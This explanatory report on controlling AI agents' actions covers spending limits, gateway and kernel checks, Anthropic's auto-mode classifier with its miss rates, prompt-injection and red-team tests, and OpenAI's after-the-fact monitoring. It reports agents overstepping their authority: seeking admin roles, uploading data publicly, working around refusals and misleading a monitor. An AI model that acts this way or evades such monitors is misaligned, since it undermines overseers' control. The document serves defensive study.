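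All of this assumes that the facts are right. The amount of a refund is a fact, but whether an email contains personal data is a judgement, and any program that makes it will sometimes be wrong, so the rule can no longer guarantee that it will stop every forbidden action. If a check misses 5% of forbidden actions and an agent attempts ten, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%, assuming the misses are independent. When an action can't be undone, the company has to make the check stricter and accept more false alarms. In one of Ray's experiments, a small AI model checked another agent's calls. Successful attacks fell from 4.7% to 0.4%, but the check blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

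Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. When Ray ran 389 cases with and without this check, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. A fixed rule could have the same effect. For example, an agent that cannot issue a refund might instead email the customer to say that her money is on its way. A weakness of the flag-only mode is that its log shows which calls a rule would have blocked but not what the agent would have tried instead.

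### Limits taken from the request and from past work

Someone has to choose the numbers in these rules, and a limit that suits one task may make no sense for another. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a project from the AI company Perplexity with researchers at Purdue and Rutgers, sets the limits separately for each task.

Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts any explicit limits on who may receive an email, the size of one transfer, or the total number of emails. It also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. RATION uses past runs in that category to set a list of permitted tools and three thresholds, for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of harmless past runs stayed within.

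A deterministic monitor then checks every call. If the call breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that is not on the list, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason to the agent. If the call would exceed a threshold set from past runs, the monitor holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises that threshold by half. An agent with a threshold of 8 calls would pause at the ninth, then face a threshold of 12, then 18. These thresholds slow an agent down but never stop it permanently, so a shop should set its refund cap as an explicit limit.

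The researchers tested RATION against prompt injection on four sets of simulated tasks. Each cell below shows the figure for an agent with no defence on the left and for the same agent with RATION on the right.

| Test set | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
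| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

Du and colleagues added the limits one at a time to measure the effect of each. On AgentDyn, explicit limits on single actions reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 53.7% to 22.4%, and explicit limits on totals reduced it to 9.1%. Adding the list of permitted tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds from past runs lowered it to 1.4%, though the thresholds also reduced the tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. On DTap's telecoms tasks, limits on totals made much less difference (17.2% to 14.7%) and the thresholds did not reduce successful attacks. Cumulative limits clearly help in some settings, but limits on single actions accounted for most of the improvement on both AgentDyn and the telecoms tasks.

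These results may overstate how well the method works in practice. The past runs came from the same test sets as the new tasks, whereas a real company's records are messier. If the shop's logs included a few agents that had repeated refunds unnoticed, the thresholds would be too high. When the researchers tuned attacks against RATION on the telecoms tasks, the success rate also rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. An additional safeguard then reduced the tuned attacks' success rate to 1.2%.

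RATION trusts whoever makes the request, which is another problem for the shop. This trust makes sense for a personal assistant, whose user decides how much of her own money it can spend. But a customer asking for a refund is spending the shop's money, and she could ask for $5,000. The shop's agent would have to take its limits from the shop's policy.

### Actions that never reach the check

A rule can stop an action only if the action passes through the point where the rule is checked. An agent that can run code, for instance, may be able to open a network connection without making a tool call that a gateway could intercept. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can become an action and compares them with the places where companies put their checks. The most basic kind of gateway reliably covers only one of the 15, and checks built into the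 harness cover five. Five paths bypass every arrangement except a check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a company cannot cover them by adding more gateways.

The researchers then ran 15 scripted actions through real products and used a sensor in the kernel to record what happened. Together, a gateway and the harness's own checks covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, such as writing files and connecting directly to the network, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a product that works in the kernel, missed all seven tool calls but checked seven of the other eight actions.

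Using both approaches together would presumably have covered 14 of the 15, though the researchers did not test this. ActPlane could not have replaced the gateway. A kernel-level check receives events such as "this program opened that file", with no tool name, so it cannot apply a $500 limit on refunds.

The researchers chose the actions, which covered only four of the paths, and worked out the other paths by analysis. They also counted an action as checked if it reached any check, even if the verdict was wrong. The figure of 8 in 15 therefore does not mean that about half of what agents do in real companies goes unchecked.

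The shop's agent is an easy case because it has four tools and cannot run code, so everything it does is a tool call that goes through the gateway. If the shop gave it a general tool for running programs, the refund cap would hold only as long as the agent had no other way to reach the payment system. Kaptein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and would restrict or isolate code execution in any high-risk use. Limiting the actions available to an agent therefore reduces the harm it can do and makes the remaining rules enforceable.

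### Limits that travel with the payment

Another way to address the problem of coverage is to have the bank or card network enforce the limit. However an agent sends a payment, it has to go through one of them, which can refuse it.

IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy technology company, does something like this for its own payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a digital credential that is valid only for that run. It specifies which employees' records the agent can use, the rates for government contributions, the limits on expense claims and the maximum for the combined bank transfer, which is the total of base salaries plus a margin. Every action then goes through a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of computer hardware, which compares it with the credential and blocks anything out of scope. The agent works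 with reference codes and never receives salary figures or bank details, so an attacker who took control of it would not find that data.

IMDA's description gives no figures on how many errors the system has stopped, and the ceiling on the transfer would let through a mistake smaller than the margin. The approach would still suit the shop well, because a credential that allowed one refund of up to $40 on order 112 would make the second kettle refund fail at the payment system, whatever information the agent had about the first.

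The card networks introduced comparable schemes for agents that buy things. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and announced it in March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record that connects the cardholder's identity, her instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase. Such a record may also matter in a legal dispute. *Payment Mandate*, part of the specification for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), sets out the limits that an authorisation can contain, including permitted payees, a range for the amount, conditions for reuse and a total budget across all uses. A draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, lists much the same limits in Verifiable Intent and proposes a way to add conditions about the agent's environment.

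Visa (2026) included spending controls in Intelligent Commerce Connect, which it launched in April. Shoppers using Visa's system can set a dollar limit, choose categories of merchant or ask to approve purchases in real time, and these settings load directly into Visa's network, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. In June, Mastercard (2026) introduced Agent Pay for Machines, a service for very small and frequent payments between programs. It automatically applies the spending limits an organisation has set.

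These are companies' descriptions of their own products, and none of them reports how often the limits have stopped a bad payment. A limit in the network also needs as much care as any other rule. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase offers developers a cap on each payment and a rolling cap on the total. According to its documentation, applying the per-payment cap to one currency leaves payments in every other currency uncapped. Someone who had not read this might believe that a $100 cap prevents the agent from ever spending more than $100 at a time.

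### Do rules block too much?

There is good evidence that fixed rules can stop useful work, which is the usual objection to them. Du and colleagues tested an older defence that chooses a short list of tools before each task and removes the rest. On DTap it reduced successful attacks to 11.2%, better than RATION, but the tasks completed under attack fell from 65.7% to 27.3%. On AgentDyn it stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks.

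Kang and colleagues found a similar drawback in a setting closer to the shop's. They gave an airline's customer-service agent 50 simulated tasks, about half of which called for a change the policy allowed and half for a refusal. ToolGuard, a system that turns a written policy into code, raised the rate of correct refusals from 86.5% to 96.9%, but completed changes fell by about half, from 43.3% to 21.2%.

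This result is weaker evidence against fixed rules than it appears. Kang and colleagues ran each task four times, and the agent completed 19.2% of permitted changes on all four attempts with or without the rules, so the loss seems to have come from tasks that it managed only some of the time. The study also had only 26 tasks of this kind and compared ToolGuard with the researchers' own systems. One of those systems, which uses an AI model to check each change, refused correctly every time and completed 44.2% of permitted changes. This suggests that the problem was ToolGuard's particular rules rather than checking actions in general. RATION's results support this interpretation, since its limits reduced completed work by at most five percentage points when there was no attack.

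A company can also soften a rule by holding an action for staff to review instead of blocking it. If a customer returns three $400 coffee machines in one day, the shop's daily cap stops a legitimate refund, but a staff member can release it in a minute. This works as long as such cases are rare, since hundreds of holds a day would overload the staff.

The other half of the objection, that rules cannot express intent, is harder to answer. Suppose two customers each ask for $400 back, one for a machine that arrived broken and one for a machine she broke herself. The tool calls, amounts and histories are identical. The shop's limits also wouldn't stop an overeager agent from refunding a delivery charge that nobody had asked about, because the payment is small, the order is real and the money goes to the right person. The shop could write a rule against that once it had happened, but it can't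 list every unwanted action in advance. RATION gets closer to capturing intent by turning each request into limits, but it relies on a language model to do so, and if the model misreads the request, the monitor will enforce the wrong limit. IMDA, which generally prefers fixed rules for high-risk actions, accepts that a model may do better where nobody can define the harm precisely. A person or a model has to read the conversation to judge whether the shop would have wanted the refund.

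## How well can a second AI model judge an agent's actions?

The user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" may have meant only the copies on her own computer, but another user could use the same words to mean the shared ones too. No fixed rule can separate the two cases, so some companies use a model-based check, in which a second AI model reads the conversation and decides whether the action should go ahead.

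The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for most individual and team subscribers in August. According to Anthropic's user documentation, *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in recent versions normally start in auto mode on every plan.

### From proposed action to verdict

Most actions never reach the second model. In the March design, the harness first allowed tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and any action the user had approved in advance. It then allowed edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review and reverse them. Auto mode suspends broad approvals, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the second model's check.

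Everything else goes to the classifier, the second model, including commands to the operating system, web requests and changes outside the project. At launch this was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5. It works in two stages:

1. The classifier answers yes or no without any reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs.
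2. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier receives the same material again, with an instruction to reason carefully. This second verdict decides.

The classifier's prompt contains more than twenty rules on what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or disabling security controls. It also covers how to interpret the user. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission. Under these rules, the classifier should block the deletion of shared branches, because the request was vague and the branches can't be recovered.

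After a block, the agent continues the task with a reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer method. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that the classifier blocked inside the company. In the first, the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the second, the agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, and had queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, the agent requested a role with full administrative control when a user had asked for read-only access to billing data.

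A fixed rule against public uploads could have stopped the first case. A rule for the third would be harder to write, because an administrator may legitimately request an administrator's role. The request was wrong only because it didn't match what this user had asked for. Anthropic chose the three cases, so they show what the classifier can do but not how often it does it.

### What the classifier reads

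At launch, the classifier read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations because an agent that has chosen a bad action may also produce a convincing argument for it. Mythos 5's reasoning did later mislead a different Anthropic monitor. Anthropic also removed the results of tool calls, where an attacker's hidden instructions are most likely to appear.

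In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also read explanations and tool results, possibly because a longer record is harder to read. When it read only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Hiding tool results may remove information the classifier needs to identify what an action refers to. Suppose a customer asks the shop for a refund without giving an order number, and the agent looks up her account and requests "refund order 112, $40". Without the lookup result, the classifier cannot check whether order 112 is hers.

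Anthropic accepted this limitation to keep attackers' text away from the classifier, but it has since used ordinary software to supply some of the missing facts. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and gives the classifier the result. It also checks whether code is about to go to a public or private destination. The shop's gateway could do the same by adding the name of the customer who placed order 112.

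The agent itself still has to read web pages, files and emails. A separate program scans this material first and adds a warning if it looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. To succeed, an attack would therefore have to mislead the agent despite any warning and result in an action that the classifier accepts as something the user wanted.

### When one agent hands work to another

An agent may delegate part of a task to a second agent, often called a subagent. The first agent's instruction then appears in the subagent's record where a user's message would normally be, so every delegated task looks authorised to a classifier that checks for the user's permission.

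Auto mode handles this with three checks. The classifier reviews the task when the agent delegates it, while the record still shows that the agent, not the user, chose it. It then reviews the subagent's actions in the usual way. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and its report, in case something the subagent read had redirected it. If this review finds a problem, the first agent still receives the report, but with a warning at the top. Newer versions also review the messages that agents send each other.

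The shop would face the same problem if one agent read complaints and another issued refunds. The second agent would receive only "refund order 112, $40", so checking that agent alone could not establish that a customer had complained.

### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic measured auto mode on three sets of actions. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the check blocks, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through.

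| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes false alarms. Of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage alone would block about 850, and both stages together about 40. Adding the second stage also raises the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. It can only release actions that the first stage has flagged, so it cannot catch anything the first stage missed.

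Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it is the most relevant of these results because the actions came from agents doing real work. But the sample has only 52 actions, so by a standard statistical estimate the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic's employees had refused or later flagged every action in it. In a later study comparing auto mode with human reviewers, auto mode missed 11% of planted dangerous commands, which is within that range.

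### How often a block is deserved

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds as if nearly every block must be justified. Whether it is depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 calls are dangerous:

- The check catches 83% of the 10 dangerous calls, or about 8.
- It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless calls, or about 40.
- Of roughly 48 blocks, 8 are deserved, which is one in six.

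If 100 of the calls were dangerous, the check would catch 83 of them and block about 40 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its blocks would be correct. Nobody knows the real proportion of dangerous calls, or therefore what share of auto mode's blocks are correct.

This makes reports from customers hard to interpret. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business software company, included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto's figure could therefore come entirely from false alarms, although an engineer there said that the blocks he saw made sense, which is some evidence against that.

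False blocks are tolerable in auto mode because the agent usually only has to make one more attempt after each. They would be a bigger problem for the shop if each one sent a waiting customer to a member of staff.

### How often something gets through

Misses add up over repeated attempts, as they do for an imperfect rule. At a miss rate of 17%, if an agent attempts five dangerous actions and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

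1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 61%

With the range that the small sample allows, the answer could be anything from just under 40% to over 80%.

Misses are unlikely to be fully independent. When an agent tries to delete five shared branches, the classifier may well allow all five if it has misread the user's request, and may block them all if it hasn't. If misses occur together like this, the chance of at least one is closer to 17%. An agent that keeps trying new methods after each block could raise that chance, which is one reason to limit the number of blocks before a person steps in.

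### Most misses concern consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed change to a program, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

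Under the current documentation, a user who consents to a dangerous action has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history) is not enough, because the user hasn't specified the branch. An approval normally covers one action, and the user has to say so if she wants it to cover later ones. Anthropic also specifies some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should never approve, even if the user consents.

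The same problem arises at the shop when a customer writes "please sort this out" after a late delivery. The customer has not asked for a refund, and the shop has not agreed to give one. A classifier would have to detect both facts, and the second depends on the shop's policy, which may not appear in the conversation.

Error rates rise steeply when permission is unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that auto mode missed 81% of out-of-scope actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They attribute this result to a workload very different from Anthropic's. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, investigated why the errors occur by testing Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks.

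In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files belonging to a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't mention this limit. Across the three products, the checks approved between 54% and 93% of actions that went beyond what the answer key allows. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions, so their verdicts were hardly better than chance.

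Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch, and had the products judge the same actions again. The table covers the 143 out-of-scope actions and the permitted ones. Each arrow goes from the result with the original request to the result with the clarified request.

| Product | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
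| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Most of the original errors therefore came from missing information rather than poor judgment. For 132 of the 143 actions, the limit appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no check could have applied it. Stating the limits also helped the agents, which proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they repeated all the tasks.

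Using a stronger classifier model did not make up for an unclear request. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with a stronger classifier from the same company. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and auto mode blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On another set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

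Once the limits were clear, the classifier's accuracy depended heavily on what it could read. Some commands cancel a job by its number, and only an earlier lookup shows whose job it is. In a separate test across several models, the checks missed 60% of wrong cancellations without the lookup and 4% with it. Anthropic accepted this kind of increase in missed errors when it hid tool results, and the increase is larger than the company's description suggests. Yang and colleagues did not put an attacker's text in the tool results, though, so they did not measure what Anthropic gained by hiding them.

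Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so a single verdict depends partly on chance. Codex approved 16 actions that its own check had rated as poorly authorised, mostly because it considered the damage small or reversible. A company has to decide whether a lack of permission is enough to block an action or only counts against it.

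The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a real user will forget things. The shop has an advantage because it can write its refund policy once and give it to both the agent and the classifier, while a programmer gives new instructions for every task.

### What the command does not show

Even a classifier that interprets the user's intent perfectly may be unable to predict what a command will do. Many commands run other programs, whose contents don't appear in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes temporary files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history, because each project defines "clean" in its own file.

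The Caper system runs an agent's command in an isolated container with no network connection before a second model judges it. Caper records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted, then gives the second model a short report. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, Caper restores the container to its earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

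The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool also damages a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a broader set of 682 tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge in both cases, so the figures for auto mode measure Anthropic's design with another company's model.

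The check blocked far fewer harmless twins when the model had a report of what a command had actually done. When the model had to predict the effects instead, the harm rate was 3.9%, but the check blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, the check blocked only 1.0% of them, though the harm rate was higher, at 7.8%.

The shop could not use this method for refunds or emails, because a trial run has to be reversible and a payment can't be reversed once it has left the account. The method would work for refunds only if the payment system could report what a refund would do without issuing it.

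### Tests against attackers

For its August results, Anthropic also commissioned tests of deliberate attacks.

Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the ones that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic fixed more than the examples it was given. The 7% can't be compared with the 17%, because these attacks were artificial and more malicious than what Claude does unprompted.

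Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of when a check should block a risky change. Blocking it as soon as the agent writes it will stop a lot of work that would never have done harm, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to catch it.

The other August test compared auto mode with Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent for Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that Codex runs most actions in a sandbox without review, and a second agent judges only the actions that need to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed review and the second agent refused 7. It correctly refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the second agent into approving commands,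 and that it does not review what happens inside the sandbox.

Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against both products as they stood in July. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Most of auto mode's apparent advantage comes from the underlying models. With auto mode switched off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so Anthropic's classifier had almost nothing left to stop. With Auto-review switched off, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time, and turning it on prevented more than two-thirds of them. The test therefore reveals very little about how well Anthropic's classifier works.

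The comparison is also dated, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results, and both products have changed since. A score of zero also doesn't mean that auto mode is secure. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on it that he says works 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

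### A test nearer to the shop's work

The results so far all come from coding. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 scenarios in six kinds of office work, 118 of them in customer service. In about a third of the scenarios, a tool returned something awkward, such as an error, several possible matches or a hidden instruction. An agent passed a scenario if it followed the one correct sequence of tool calls and gave a correct answer.

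The researchers, most of whom work at the AI company Vectara, built three guardrails that examine each tool call before it runs:

- *Argument validation* looks for missing or implausible details, such as a refund request without a customer number.
- *Tool coverage* looks for steps that the agent has skipped, such as cancelling an order without checking whether the customer may cancel it.
- *Relevance and cost* looks for calls that are redundant or beside the point.

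Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs all three checks using the conversation and the list of tools. If any check reveals a fault, the agent receives an explanation and may try again up to twice. If the second retry also fails, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

Unlike auto mode, these guardrails check for incompetence as well as danger. In the setting where the researchers tested them, skipped steps accounted for 46% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures, and repeated calls for another 22%. The third guardrail might detect a second refund for the same kettle, but only if the earlier refund appears in the conversation.

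Without guardrails, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the 580 scenarios. With them, it passed 30 of those 151, or about 20%, and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed before, so its success rate rose from 74% to 79%. Agents do not behave identically each time, so chance may explain a few of the 30, but a lot of random variation would have produced more than two new failures. Across six models, the guardrails raised the success rate by between 2.8 and 7.7 percentage points, while safety instructions in the prompt added almost nothing for the strongest models.

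The guardrails helped, but four in five failures remained. Some of these were wrong answers, which a check on tool calls cannot correct. The result may also slightly overstate the guardrails' benefit, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write the scenarios and graded the results, so any blind spot it has would affect both. However, its grades matched human judgments in 56 of the 60 cases that the researchers checked.

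### Actions that users keep for themselves

Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed set similar limits. An engineer at Gusto turns auto mode off when he works on production infrastructure. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people, and an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro personally reviews the comments Claude writes on colleagues' work.

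Their choice makes sense given the evidence. A sent message can't be taken back, and to judge whether it is appropriate, a second model has to guess what the sender would have wanted to say. The shop could let a classifier judge small refunds within its fixed caps, where a miss costs $40, and hold any email to more than one customer for staff to review.

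## What can be caught only after the action?

Staff at the shop can read an email to the whole customer list before it goes out, but they cannot check everything the agent does first. Most of its actions will run after a quick check or none, and a slower review afterward has to find any problems that were missed.

### Why some review has to wait

Some mistakes become visible only when many actions are reviewed together. Suppose customers learn that the agent will refund an $8 delivery charge to anyone who writes that the courier was rude. Each refund is small, falls within the caps and makes sense in its own conversation, so a classifier that checks them one at a time has no basis for flagging any of them. The pattern becomes obvious when a reviewer compares this month's 300 such refunds with last month's 40 and notices that most of the complaints use the same sentence.

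Careful review is also too slow and expensive to run before every step. Rereading the whole trajectory, including the proposed step, before each action in a 100-step task means reading 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps, compared with 100 for a single review at the end. Software can reuse some of the earlier reading, but the agent still has to wait for each review. At 20 seconds per review, that adds about 33 minutes to the task.

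Even after the fact, there may be too much to read carefully. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched 481 million old transcripts. A quick first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the scan flagged. Claude therefore never saw any transcript that the scan wrongly discarded. Anthropic's first review missed the January intrusion in much the same way, because the AI agent it used to find test runs with possible internet access overlooked some of them.

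### What delay costs

A reversible action can usually be undone without loss only until a certain time, and a review before then is about as good as a check before the action. If the shop's agent moves a delivery to the wrong day, for example, a reviewer can move it back at no cost until the van leaves at five. After that, the shop has to pay for a wasted trip.

If the agent emails one customer's address to another, a review one minute later is too late to prevent the disclosure. A quick review still limits further harm, because the shop can ask the recipient to delete the message, warn the customer whose address was disclosed and fix the fault before the agent repeats it.

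The loss from a repeated error grows the longer it goes unreviewed. If a faulty instruction leads the agent to pay twelve undeserved $40 refunds an hour, a review after half an hour limits the loss to $240, while a daily review could let it reach $11,520.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the dangers the company's models pose. It addresses reversible and irreversible threats from agents used inside the company in separate arguments, and describes monitoring after the fact separately from measures that block an action.

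A company can sometimes make time for a review by delaying an action's effect, as Railway did with its 48-hour wait before deletions. The shop could hold outgoing emails for half an hour, or send refunds to the bank in one batch each evening, so a reviewer could remove a bad one from the queue. Most customers would accept a refund that arrives a few hours later, but an email saying the courier is ten minutes away can't be delayed.

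### What a log has to record

A later review depends on what the company recorded at the time. An audit log is a record of an agent's actions that lets someone else work out what happened. The table lists seven things the shop's log should contain, using the tenth refund for the cracked kettle as an example.

| What to record | Entry for the tenth refund | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
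| Which agent acted | Customer-service agent, with the model and instructions in use that day | Whether a new model or instruction caused the error, and whom else it affected |
| On whose authority | The logged-in customer's request, under the shop's refund policy | Whether the person asking was entitled to the refund |
| What it had read | The complaint, order 112 and nine error messages | Why it tried again, or whether a hidden instruction redirected it |
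| The exact call | Refund order 112, $40, at 14:02:31 | What the agent did, as opposed to what it told the customer |
| The policy decision | Allowed: under $500, and $400 in total today | Whether a rule was wrong or never ran |
| The result | Confirmation from the payment system, and $40 paid by the bank | Whether any money moved |
| Any human approval | None required | Whether a person agreed, and what that person saw |

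It is easy to log the wrong result. A log that only copied the payment system's replies, including its false errors, would list nine failed refunds and one success. The shop has to add the bank's record to learn that it paid ten times.

A missing policy decision is also useful because it shows that a check did not run. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes the company's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. If every action's log entry has a field for the policy decision, counting the empty fields would reveal such a gap within a day. The same blog describes an incident in which Anthropic could not confirm part of what happened because it had no monitoring record.

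A log can fairly be judged by whether it lets a company answer outsiders' questions after an incident. The office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered its questions about the summer's incidents. The office wanted to know which models, dates and kinds of test the 141,006 reviewed runs covered, what instructions the models had received, and what their written reasoning showed. A company can answer such questions only if it stored the model's version, instructions and reasoning with each run.

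The agent must also be unable to alter the record. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence and still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do. Rein, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that companies should protect their logging systems as carefully as any other part of their security, because agents may get better at concealment. At the shop, the gateway should write the log, and the agent's credentials should not let it edit or delete entries. Rein would also treat anything the agent wrote as untrusted, since it might mislead a monitor that reads the log.

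The text the agent read is often the most useful part of the log, but it is also the most intrusive. Customers mention illnesses, divorces and unpaid bills to explain why they need a refund, and a full log gathers these details in one place with their addresses. The shop could store a reference to each record instead of a copy, but an investigator would then see the current record, which may differ from what the agent saw. It could also delete the text after 30 days and keep only the calls and verdicts. But if the shop then discovered an incident after seven months, as Anthropic did, it would know that its agent had emailed a stranger but not what had prompted the email. The law may decide part of this by requiring a company to keep certain logs. The shop can also limit how much of the log people read by having software do most of the reading.

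### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI takes this approach with the coding agents its employees use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) summarises the account the company gave in March. After a session ends, a monitor built on the GPT-5.4 Thinking model receives the full record of messages, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules, and assigns each suspicious case a category and a severity. The more serious cases go to people for review within 30 minutes. OpenAI argues that this also protects privacy, because employees see only the sessions the monitor has flagged.

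The 30 minutes start when the session ends, so an agent that does something harmful early in a six-hour session could keep working for hours before anyone looks. OpenAI says it would like to shorten the delay and perhaps eventually check actions before they run.

Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own plan.

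Most of what the monitor found was overeager action, in which agents were too willing to work around a restriction to finish what the user had asked for, especially when the wording of the request encouraged it. In one case, an agent that had been refused access tried several ways around the refusal before it switched to a permitted method. OpenAI traced this partly to its own instructions and rewrote them, after which similar incidents became rarer but did not stop. Reading whole sessions afterwards has a real advantage here, because OpenAI might never have found the faulty instructions if a check had merely blocked the agent.

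The alert count is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave. Even if "tens of millions" means only 20 million, 1,000 alerts come to one trajectory in 20,000, but OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real work. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they happen to notice, and a monitor is most needed for the rest. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI says the test was easier than real use in several respects.

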